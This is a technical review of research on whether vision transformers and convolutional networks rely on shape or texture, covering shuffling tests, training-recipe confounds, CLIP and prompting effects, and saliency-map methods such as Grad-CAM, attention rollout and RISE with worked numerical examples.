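*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) had already given evidence that label-trained ViTs depend little on how the parts of an image are arranged. Naseer and colleagues found that ViTs tolerate missing patches well. With half of each image blacked out, DeiT-S still classified 70% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50. They wondered whether the position embeddings let the ViT fill in what was missing, so they shuffled the patches to see how much the order mattered.

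The DeiT models kept more of their accuracy under shuffling than the CNNs did. A DeiT without position embeddings tolerated shuffling even better and still performed reasonably well on ordinary images. Naseer and colleagues conclude that position embeddings contribute only limited structural information, and they attribute the tolerance to the way attention adapts to each image's content.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. As *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) sets out, self-attention is permutation-equivariant:

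$$\text{Attn}(PX)=P\,\text{Attn}(X)$$

Here $X$ is the list of patch tokens and $P$ reorders them. Reordering the input reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else. In a ViT without position embeddings, the class token is therefore the same for any patch order. Such a model can compare the contents of distant patches, but it can't distinguish an image of a cat from the same image with its patches shuffled.

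ViTs' tolerance of shuffling, often listed among their strengths, counts against the idea that they rely on global shape. Cutting an image into small squares and shuffling them destroys the arrangement of the whole object, so a network that still names the object must be using other evidence, such as texture or pieces of contour inside each square. Naseer and colleagues themselves note that a network relying only on texture could be expected to do well when an object loses part of its spatial structure. ViTs can tolerate shuffling and still have a higher shape bias if many of their shape answers come from local contours.

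As in any test that suppresses a cue, the network may be relying on other cues that it doesn't need in intact pictures. The anagrams avoid this problem because they can't be solved from local evidence, and the label-trained ViT solved few of them.

Shuffling the squares of an image is an easier test for a ViT than for a CNN, for a reason unrelated to shape. The DeiT models' accuracy on shuffled images peaked when the squares matched their 196 patches, because the false edges from shuffling then fell between patches and left the content of every token intact. A CNN's filters move across all the borders between squares, so they respond to the false edges whatever the grid. The larger drop in the CNNs' accuracy therefore does not show that they depend more on global shape.

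The effect of shuffling also depends on the task. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) reports that LLaVA-OneVision, which uses a ViT to process images and answers questions about them, is sensitive to shuffling when the images are mathematical figures or scientific diagrams. Much of a diagram's meaning is in its layout, whereas a zebra in a photograph can be recognised from its stripes.

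### Telling figure from ground

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines global shape through a different ability, separating an object (the figure) from its surroundings (the ground). The surface inside a patch isn't enough to tell whether the patch belongs to the figure or the ground. To judge this from shape, a network has to combine information about boundaries that may be several patches away.

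The researchers examined 25 trained ViTs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal values without changing the network. They trained the probes on ordinary photographs to decide whether each patch belonged to the figure or the ground. They then replaced the textures of both regions with random textures or plain colours. A probe that relied on shape should still work on these images, unlike one that relied on texture.

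They also tested the probes on artificial images. Some showed a random shape surrounded by background. Others consisted of two regions divided by a curve, where people tend to see the convex side as the figure. The table gives the percentage of patches classified correctly by selected probes and, for comparison, by two simple rules. The position rule uses only a patch's position in the frame. The area rule starts from the true regions and chooses between them by size.

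| Model or rule | Photographs | Random textures | Surrounded shapes | Convex regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.0 |
| CLIP-L | 97.0 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2-L | 96.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 67.7 |
| DeiT-3-L | 98.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 61.8 |
| AugReg-B | 97.2 | 89.8 | 86.5 | 60.8 |
| FlexiViT-B | 95.8 | 85.8 | 78.7 | 55.5 |
| Position rule | 79.8 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 53.1 |
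| Area rule | 92.4 | 94.4 | 66.0 | 54.8 |

Most probes lost little accuracy when the textures changed, but the area rule alone reaches 94.4% on the same images, a higher score than nine of the 25 ViTs achieved. The surrounded shapes are better evidence because the area rule gets only 66.0% on them and every ViT did better than both rules. These shapes were also random, so the networks couldn't have recognised them as familiar objects. The preference for convex regions was weaker, and the researchers found no clear preference for symmetrical ones.

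The models trained on labelled images, DeiT-3, AugReg and FlexiViT, generally performed worse with random textures, though DeiT-3 did better than the other two. Label-trained ViTs were also weak on the anagrams, but the two tests measure different abilities, since a network can mark out an object without identifying it. The researchers also acknowledge that a probe shows only that the information is present in a network, not that the network uses it to choose a class.

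The study included no CNNs, so it does not compare the two families. Probes on ViTs with random weights did much worse, which shows that the trained models had learned to separate figure from ground. A trained CNN might have learned this too, and the same kind of probe could test for it in the CNN's feature maps.

### Textures in one CNN, three ViTs and people

In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) found that ViTs represent textures well, which suggests that they don't owe their success to ignoring texture. They compared VGG-19 with three ViTs: CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, which generates images piece by piece.

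They started from 5,640 photographs of textures and used three algorithms to make a synthetic version of each. The simplest versions are black-and-white patterns that keep only the relations between neighbouring pixels. The intermediate ones are greyscale and keep more structure. The most realistic ones come from an algorithm by Gatys and colleagues that matches Gram matrices from VGG-19, as style transfer does.

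To compare two sets of representations, A and B, the researchers used a measure called information imbalance:

$$II(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

The imbalance is the average rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A, multiplied by 2/$N$, where $N$ is the number of images and rank 1 is the nearest. With 1,000 images and an average rank of 50, the imbalance is 2 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.1. A value near 0 means that neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and a value near 1 means that nearness in A does not predict nearness in B. The results below are 1 minus the average imbalance over both directions, so higher values mean closer agreement.

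The three ViTs agreed with each other on every kind of texture, including the simplest. VGG-19 agreed with them only weakly on synthetic textures, but its agreement was about 0.5 on photographs of textures and 0.75 on photographs of objects. Within each ViT, the photographs and the two more realistic synthetic versions had very similar representations (0.9 or more). Within VGG-19, the similarity between any two versions was never much above 0.1.

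The researchers then showed 51 people three textures at a time for 200 milliseconds and asked which was the odd one out. People easily picked out the simplest patterns but often confused the other kinds. All three ViTs correlated significantly with this pattern of confusions, but VGG-19 didn't. Each correlation is based on only six points, one for each pair of texture types.

The low values within VGG-19 are puzzling, because the most realistic textures were made to match the photographs in VGG-19's own Gram matrices. The way the researchers summarised the networks may explain this. The main text says they averaged the tokens over all positions, which discards where each element of the texture lies, but it describes this only for the ViTs. If the VGG-19 feature maps kept information about position, a synthetic texture with the same elements in new places would count as different from the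 photograph, even though its texture was the same.

de Paolis and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, since the three ViTs share attention but had different training objectives. They acknowledge that they tested only one CNN and expect others to resemble it. They also state that all four models share ImageNet as training data, but CLIP learned from captioned images, and the DINOv2 models in the figure-ground study carry the name of a different dataset, LVD-142M. VGG-19 therefore differs from at least two of the ViTs in training data as well as in architecture.

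## How much of the difference comes from training rather than architecture?

A published ViT and a published CNN usually differ in training data, augmentation, objective and size as well as in architecture. The networks that Burgert and colleagues tested in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* are an example. The table lists the eleven that learned from class labels. An epoch is one pass through the ImageNet training images. The last column gives retained accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle, which suppresses local shape.

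| Network | Type | Weights (millions) | Extra training data | Epochs | CutMix | Retained after shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | CNN | 5 | none | 600 | no | 21.7% |
| EfficientNet | CNN | 30 | JFT | 350 | no | 24.0% |
| ResNet50-standard | CNN | 26 | none | 100 | no | 27.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | CNN | 24 | none | 600 | no | 42.3% |
| ConvMixer | CNN | 21 | none | 150 | yes | 43.7% |
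| ConvNeXt | CNN | 29 | none | 300 | yes | 60.6% |
| ResNet50-sota | CNN | 26 | none | 600 | yes | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | CNN | 29 | full ImageNet | 300 | yes | 64.7% |
| ViT | transformer | 87 | full ImageNet | 300 | yes | 63.6% |
| Swin | transformer | 88 | none | 300 | yes | 71.3% |
| DeiT | transformer | 87 | none | 300 | yes | 73.0% |

All three transformers were trained with CutMix, which pastes rectangles into images and leaves straight false edges, much as the shuffle does. The seven networks trained with CutMix, four of them CNNs, all retained more accuracy under the shuffle than the four trained without CutMix. Random Erasing can't explain this difference, because MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetV2 used it too. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between augmentation and test may have influenced their results. But CutMix came with other training changes, and the researchers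 pieced the recipes together from papers, code and model pages, so a few entries may be wrong. Training one network with and without CutMix would test its effect directly.

Among the closer matches in the table, ConvNeXt, Swin and DeiT trained for equally long on the same images with much the same augmentation. After the shuffle, the two transformers retained 11 and 12 percentage points more than ConvNeXt, but both are three times its size. After the texture filter, all three were within about two points of each other. The ViT and DeiT have the same size and basic design, yet DeiT retained 9 points more after the shuffle, so training alone can produce a gap nearly that large. But MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetV2 have the same listed training recipe and are 21 points apart, which suggests that the gap comes from design or size.

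EfficientNet may also have scored low because it was trained on images 456 pixels wide but tested on images 224 pixels wide. Even on the unaltered photographs, it was the least accurate network in the study.

### Stylised training images

The largest change in shape bias came from changing the training images. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting set, Stylized-ImageNet, a lemur keeps its outline but has brushstrokes instead of fur. The researchers made the cue-conflict test images with a different style-transfer method, so that a network couldn't do well on the test just by getting used to the method used in training.

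BagNets were trained on the stylised images to check that local texture no longer revealed the correct class. The BagNet with 9-pixel receptive fields ranked the correct class among its top five for 70% of ordinary images but only 10% of stylised ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell only from 93% to 79%.

The table shows how the training changed ResNet-50's accuracy and shape bias. The accuracies are from the original article, and the shape-bias figures are from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann's later study of error consistency.

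| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| photographs | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| stylised | 60.2% | 81.4% |
| both | 74.6% | 34.7% |
| both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 20.5% |

The CNN went from a strong preference for texture to a strong preference for shape with no change to its layers. Adding photographs to the training mixture removed most of the shape preference, and a final round of training on photographs removed the rest.

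The network in the last row is the only one that beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, yet it had no more shape bias than that network did. This is hard to reconcile with the second half of the article's title, which claims that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The stylised images may have helped in some other way, for instance by adding variety.

### Cropping, colour and noise

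Less artificial training can also have a large effect. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) raised ResNet-50's shape bias above 60% by altering the training photographs in ordinary ways and training for longer.

One test of whether CNNs have difficulty learning shape used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small S's. The large letter serves as the shape and the small one as the texture, so the two cues differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter. Convolution therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning shape. The experiment doesn't show which cue a CNN relies on when both predict the label, which is the situation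 Kayyam's squares and circles were meant to test.

Hermann and colleagues also tested the effect of random cropping, which usually cuts out a piece covering 8% to 100% of the photograph and enlarges it to full size. A small piece of a cat contains plenty of fur but little of the outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable cue. When the researchers always used the centre of the photograph instead, shape bias rose in all four CNNs they tested, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, for example from 76.6% to 70.7% in ResNet-50.

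Next they added alterations to the ordinary recipe one after another. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random crops only | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
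| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations on more images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + 270 epochs instead of 90 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the rise doesn't come only from fewer texture answers. The final network also classified 30.5% of sketches correctly, compared with 22.4% for the baseline.

Augmentation also mattered more than the training objective. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 without class labels in several ways, then fitted a classifier on top. A network trained to predict an image's rotation reached a shape bias of 32%, against 22% for ordinary training with labels. SimCLR, a contrastive method, reached 37%. But SimCLR uses colour distortion and blur, and a network trained on labels with the same augmentation reached 40%. *Partial success in closing the gap between human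 and machine vision* similarly reports that networks trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentation coped with altered images just as SimCLR did.

This evidence doesn't prove that augmentation gave the ViTs their higher shape bias. Kim and colleagues found that training on mixed images didn't raise shape bias in the ResNet-50s they tested. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, Cutout, which blanks out a rectangle of the image, had little effect (shape bias was 21.4% with it and 19.5% without). Mixing and erasing are the most distinctive parts of the transformer recipe, but they seem to have little effect on shape bias, so colour changes are a better candidate for the cause.

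### A ViT with a separate token for shape

Naseer and colleagues repeated the stylised training with transformers. DeiT-S, which is about as large as ResNet-50, reached a shape bias of 93%, compared with 81% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. But this training lowered its ImageNet accuracy to only 52.5%.

The 12-point lead over ResNet-50 may partly reflect training, because the training recipes probably differed again. Naseer and colleagues used no augmentation on the stylised images because it made training unstable. If the ResNet-50 was trained with random crops, as is standard, the cropping would have reduced its shape bias.

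To avoid the loss of accuracy, they tried distillation. The teacher was the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, and the student was a DeiT with an additional shape token next to its class token. Both tokens gather information from the same patches, and each can produce its own prediction:

| Model | Prediction from | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T, stylised images only | class token | 40.5% | 87% |
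| DeiT-T, distilled | class token | 71.8% | 35% |
| DeiT-T, distilled | shape token | 63.4% | 44% |
| DeiT-S, stylised images only | class token | 52.5% | 93% |
| DeiT-S, distilled | class token | 75.3% | 39% |
| DeiT-S, distilled | shape token | 67.7% | 47% |

A single network can thus have two different shape biases, depending on which token it uses to classify the image. The two tokens also learned different representations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.68 in DeiT-S and 0.35 in the smaller DeiT-T, compared with about 0.95 between the class and distillation tokens in ordinary distillation.

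A CNN with two classifiers could probably imitate a ViT's separate shape and texture tokens, although Naseer and colleagues consider this ability unique to ViTs and hard for CNNs to copy. Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted two simple classifiers to its last feature maps, one for the shape of a cue-conflict image and one for the texture. The classifiers identified 66% of the shapes and 81% of the textures correctly, compared with 6% by chance. The network's own output matched the shape on only 16% of such images, so its feature maps contained much more shape information than its output reflected.

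The classifier identified shape less accurately when it had access only to the pooled maps. In AlexNet, shape accuracy fell across the final layers. Part of the preference for texture therefore arises late in the network, where the training labels determine which information is useful.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, so learning coats and markings helps a network tell them apart. If training data determine the cues, a network trained on another kind of image should rely on other cues. Burgert and colleagues tested this on five sets of photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images, using the same architecture (ResNet-50) and the same augmentation (random crops and mirror images) throughout.

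The sets have different numbers of classes, so the researchers rescaled accuracy to make the losses comparable:

$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{A_{sup}-A_{chance}}{A_{orig}-A_{chance}}$$

Here $A_{sup}$ is accuracy with a cue suppressed, $A_{orig}$ is accuracy on the originals and $A_{chance}$ is accuracy from random guessing. With ten classes, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 50%.

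On photographs, suppressing shape hurt the networks' performance most, while suppressing texture or colour had little effect. On medical images, the networks generally relied more on colour, which is informative in stained tissue and skin lesions. Removing it caused a substantial loss on every medical set except the chest X-rays, which are already grey. Texture mattered moderately for tissue and blood cells, and little for retinas and skin. On satellite images, suppressing texture hurt performance much more than it did in the other two domains. Many of the satellite classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are patterns without a characteristic outline.

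Pretraining complicates the comparison because most of the networks for photographs had first trained on ImageNet, while those for medical and satellite images started from random weights. When Burgert and colleagues trained on the photographs from scratch, the networks became more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour. Pretraining the satellite networks on ImageNet cut their performance losses from suppressed texture or colour by up to 20%. The overall pattern of sensitivity stayed broadly the same, so the domain of the images still appears to be the main cause of the differences.

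The results show that ResNet-50 has no fixed ranking of cues. The experiment didn't include a ViT, so it is unknown whether one would shift in the same way.

### More data and larger models

ViTs often train on more images than CNNs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* separates the effects of training data and architecture better than most comparisons. It tests 52 networks, trained on between 1 million and 940 million images, on 17 kinds of altered image, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy or blurred photographs.

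The size of the training set had the biggest effect on accuracy. CNNs trained on 14 million images or more did better than a small ViT trained on 1 million. With 1 million images each, ViTs did better than standard CNNs, and ViTs trained on 14 million improved further. The researchers describe the effects of architecture and data as additive, so comparing a ViT trained on 14 million images with a CNN trained on 1 million combines the two effects. Most of the 17 tests degrade the image rather than remove a particular cue, so the results are more about robustness than about whether a model relies on shape or texture. On the cue-conflict images, the ViTs had a higher shape bias than most of the standard CNNs.

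The most extreme case is a ViT with 22 billion weights, more than five times as many as the largest before it. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) report that its relative reliance on shape and texture was closer to people's than any earlier model's was. Without a CNN of similar size and training for comparison, we can't attribute the result to attention.

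A larger model doesn't always have a higher shape bias. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* compares two ViTs trained on the same captioned images. The larger, ViT-L/14, had a shape bias of 54%, and the smaller, ViT-B/32, had 63%. The smaller model also uses larger patches (32 pixels instead of 14), which could contribute to the difference.

Training data can even change how a ViT uses its architecture. Raghu and colleagues found in 2021 that large ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their early layers. After pretraining on JFT, some early heads attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image. More data gave the early layers of ViTs some of the locality that CNNs have by design. The highest shape-bias scores belong to ViTs trained on very large datasets, which suggests that long-range attention in the early layers is not the source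 of shape bias. If it were, the ViTs trained on less data should have had a stronger shape bias.

### Captions and prompts

ViTs trained on captioned images with CLIP have a stronger shape bias than ordinary ViTs. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of about 61% for the CLIP version of ViT-L/14, but only about 20% for the CLIP version of ResNet-50, which is no higher than for the same network after ordinary training.

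Captions seem to help vision transformers but not CNNs, which conflicts with the marked shape bias that Tu and colleagues found in CLIP models built on CNNs. The two studies may have tested different CNNs, and a modern or larger CNN may benefit from captions although ResNet-50 does not.

The effect of captions is also reversible. A ViT-L/14 that accepts larger images had a shape bias of only 32.1% after further training on ImageNet labels. The photographs don't seem to be the cause, because Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models kept their shape bias when trained on the same photographs with CLIP's own method of matching images to text. They suspect that the link between images and language sustains the preference for shape. Class labels may reward finer distinctions of surface than captions do, although this hasn't been tested separately.

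Gavrikov and colleagues then examined vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. They asked each model to choose one of the 16 categories for every cue-conflict image. In a second task, the model wrote a short description, which another program assigned to a category. Average shape bias was 61.6% for the multiple-choice questions and 63.9% for the descriptions.

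Models with the same encoder didn't always keep its shape bias. One version of LLaVA had a shape bias 4.2 percentage points above that of its CLIP encoder, and another was 3.9 points below. Prompts had a larger effect. The researchers could move shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by telling a model to identify the shape or the texture and by having a second language model search for better wording. The models still named either the shape or the texture about as often as before.

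Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the same encoder must have supplied enough information for either answer. This agrees with the findings on the shape token and on ResNet-50's feature maps. But steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape, so the models' flexibility has limits.

### The same training for both families

The most direct way to isolate the effect of architecture is to train a CNN and a transformer with the same recipe. Bai and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that CNNs, once trained with the transformers' recipe, resisted adversarial changes as well as transformers did. The transformers still did better on images unlike the training data, which Bai and colleagues attributed to self-attention.

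Wang and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2023. They built CNNs without attention that cut the image into patches, use larger filters and have fewer activation and normalisation layers. These CNNs were at least as robust as transformers. The advantage that remained after matching the training recipes therefore came from architecture, but it didn't require attention.

Both studies measured robustness, which is a poor measure of which cues a network uses. A network can withstand noise or unfamiliar styles while relying on shape, texture or both, so we can't infer from these results how the same networks would classify an image of a cat with elephant skin.

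Hermann and colleagues compared the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 with that of a ResNet-50 in which local attention replaces every convolutional layer, using the same training settings for both. The convolutional network had a shape bias of 23.2% and the attention network 20.2%. Replacing convolution with attention therefore lowered shape bias by 3 points, contrary to the popular claim that attention increases it. Augmentation alone had changed shape bias by about 36 points.

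This is the cleanest test of attention itself, but the attention covered only windows of 7×7 positions. A ViT's attention covers the whole image from the first layer, and that wider range could be what increases shape bias. Swin also uses 7×7 windows, and its low shape bias in Kim and colleagues' measurements fits this possibility. The missing experiment is to train a ViT with global attention and a CNN of equal size with the same recipe, then test both on the cue-conflict images.

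Other results suggest that architecture has some influence. Hermann and colleagues trained 16 accurate ImageNet networks with the same settings, and those with higher accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias. The two CLIP encoders that Gavrikov and colleagues compared differ by 41 points in shape bias, though they were trained the same way. That gap is much larger than the usual one between ViTs and CNNs, but size may explain some of it, since ViT-L/14 has many times as many weights as ResNet-50. The gap may also arise because captions raise shape bias only in a network with enough capacity or the right design.

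### Wider filters and wider pooling

Researchers can also test the effect of architecture by changing a CNN slightly. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) widened the pooling windows of a trained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, by dilation, which spaces out the positions each window covers. With a dilation of 2, a 3×3 window still takes nine values but skips every second position, so it spans 5×5 positions. Pooling has no weights, so they could make this change without retraining the filters. They trained only the final classification layer, on six small image datasets.

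They also tested an older variant whose 3×3 filters have a dilation of 3. Unlike the network with dilated pooling, this one had been trained on ImageNet with its wider filters. To rank the image sets from shape to texture, they smoothed away fine detail and measured how similar each image remained to the original, with a score of 1 meaning no change.

| Image set | Similarity after smoothing | Ordinary network | Dilated filters | Dilated pooling |
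|---|---|---|---|---|
| sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 57.6% | 53.6% |
| silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 75.1% | 69.2% |
| traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 45.0% | 58.7% |

Sawada and colleagues conclude that dilated pooling induces a shape bias. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured accuracy and ran no cue-conflict test. Accuracy rose on two image sets and fell on four, including the sketches, which a shape bias should have helped most. The gains were also small, since half a percentage point on the silhouettes is about 7 of 1,400 images.

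The large loss on dog breeds may have another explanation. The frozen filters were trained with ordinary pooling, so wider windows gave the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. That mismatch alone could lower accuracy, especially on the dog photographs, which come from ImageNet, the dataset the filters were best adapted to.

The network with dilated filters is stronger evidence that architecture matters, because its weights had adapted to the wider spacing. It improved on the sketches, silhouettes, faces and signs, hardly changed on the textures and lost 26.5 points on the dogs. This pattern fits a shift away from fine surface detail, and CNNs with wider receptive fields also tend to have a higher shape bias. Testing all three versions on the cue-conflict images, and counting shape and texture answers separately, would show whether either change makes a CNN better at recognizing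 shape or only worse at recognizing texture.

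## How is a saliency map made for each kind of network?

The experiments described so far altered the image or the training and recorded how a network's predictions changed. A saliency map instead explains one prediction on one image. Some methods for making these maps use a network's internal values, so they work on only one type of network. Others need only the network's inputs and outputs. The maps for two networks can therefore differ because they were made with different methods, even when the networks rely on the same regions.

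### Input gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel by how strongly the class score responds to a small change in it:

$$M^c_p=\left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

Here $x_p$ is the value of pixel $p$, and $y^c$ is the network's score for class $c$ before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. In a colour image, each pixel has three such derivatives, and the map usually keeps the largest. A single backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives all the derivatives. The method works on both CNNs and ViTs and produces a map with one value per pixel.

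A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose a score rises with the amount of visible fur $x$ until it reaches a ceiling, so that $y=\min(2x,1)$. At $x=1$ the gradient is zero, although the fur alone produced the score. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line of images from a baseline, such as a grey or heavily blurred picture, to the original:

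$$IG_p=(x_p-\tilde{x}_p)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y^c\big(\tilde{x}+\alpha(x-\tilde{x})\big)}{\partial x_p}\,d\alpha$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the baseline. In the fur example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1, which equals the whole score.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) found that gradient maps for different classes were nearly identical, even though each map is computed from the $y^c$ of a single class. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for either animal highlights both.

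### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps that separate the cat from the dog. Their method, Grad-CAM, uses the last convolutional layer of a CNN, where the units respond to object parts but still have a position in the image. It first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over all positions in that map:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

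where $Z$ is the number of positions. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k\Big)$$

For example, a picture with a cat on the left and a dog on the right might produce two feature maps, each with one value for the left half and one for the right. The first map responds to the cat's ears and has the values (4, 0). The second responds to the dog's muzzle and has the values (0, 3). If the weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.2, the weighted sum is (2, −0.6), and setting negative values to zero gives a final map of (2, 0). If the weights for "dog" are −0.3 and 0.6, the sum is (−1.2, 1.8), and the final map is (0, 1.8). The feature maps are the same for both classes, and only the weights change. Without the last step, the cat's map would also contain the negative evidence from the dog.

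The resulting map has the same resolution as the feature maps, 14×14 for VGG and typically 7×7 for a ResNet, so software enlarges it to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues note that such a coarse map can locate a cat without showing why the network called it a "tiger cat". Multiplying the map by a finer gradient map brings out details such as the stripes.

Grad-CAM can't be applied directly to the last layer's output in a ViT. Only the class token enters the final classifier, so the gradient is zero for every patch in that output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) used the last attention layer instead. For each head, it arranged the class token's attention weights for the 196 patches in a 14×14 grid. The 12 grids from a Base-size ViT, one per head, replace the feature maps in the Grad-CAM formula, so the resulting map combines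 attention weights rather than the feature values used for a CNN.

### Attention rollout

Attention weights show how much each token draws on the others in one layer, but by the later layers every token already contains information from many patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout to trace this mixing back to the input. It has to account for the residual connection, a shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output, so that each token keeps part of its old content. Rollout gives the shortcut and the attention equal weight:

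$$A^{(l)}=0.5\,W^{(l)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

$W^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over the heads. $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its own content. Row $i$ of $R$ estimates how much each input token contributes to token $i$ after the last layer.

Take two layers and two tokens, and suppose that only the first token enters the classifier, as the class token does in a ViT. Let the attention matrices be

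$$W^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each with the identity matrix gives

$$A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and their product is

$$R=A^{(2)}A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.52&0.48\\0.24&0.76\end{pmatrix}$$

By this estimate, 48% of the first token's final content comes from the second token: 12 percentage points (0.6 × 0.2) arrived in the first layer and 36 (0.4 × 0.9) in the second. The last layer's raw attention would give 80%. In a ViT, the saliency map is the class token's row, with the class token's own entry removed and the remaining entries arranged in the grid of patches.

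This calculation doesn't use the class, so if the network gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the rollout is the same for both. Swapping the classifier's weights for the two classes would change the prediction to "dog" but leave $R$ unchanged. In a CNN, the same swap would exchange the two classes' Grad-CAM maps.

Some articles write rollout as a product of $W^{(l)}+I$, including *GMAR* (2025), which introduces a variant that uses gradients to weight the heads. Each of these matrices is twice the one above, so the product over 12 layers is 4,096 times as large, but the ranking of the patches is the same.

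Rollout ignores the values that attention averages and the small network that processes each token afterwards. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out that a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering for the class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the tokens' contents change.

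The original evidence for rollout came from text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, blanked out one word at a time, and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. On a larger pretrained model that judged the sentiment of sentences, the correlations with input gradients were low for both methods (0.13 and 0.09).

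Rollout needs attention matrices, so it can't explain a CNN, and it doesn't suit every transformer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to a ViT but not to Swin. Swin merges tokens between stages, so its attention matrices have different sizes and can't simply be multiplied together.

### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid internal values altogether. Their method hides random parts of the image and records the network's confidence $f$ in the class each time. The score of pixel $p$ is an estimate of the average confidence when that pixel is visible:

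$$S(p)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(p)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M_i$ is one of $N$ random masks, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of a mask.

Suppose an image has only two parts, an ear and some grass, and each is visible half the time. The confidence in "cat" is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with the ear alone, 0.1 with the grass alone and 0 with neither. Each part's score is the average confidence when that part is visible, which is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 for the ear and (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5 for the grass. The grass gets a fairly high score because the ear is often visible too, so only the differences between scores within a map are informative.

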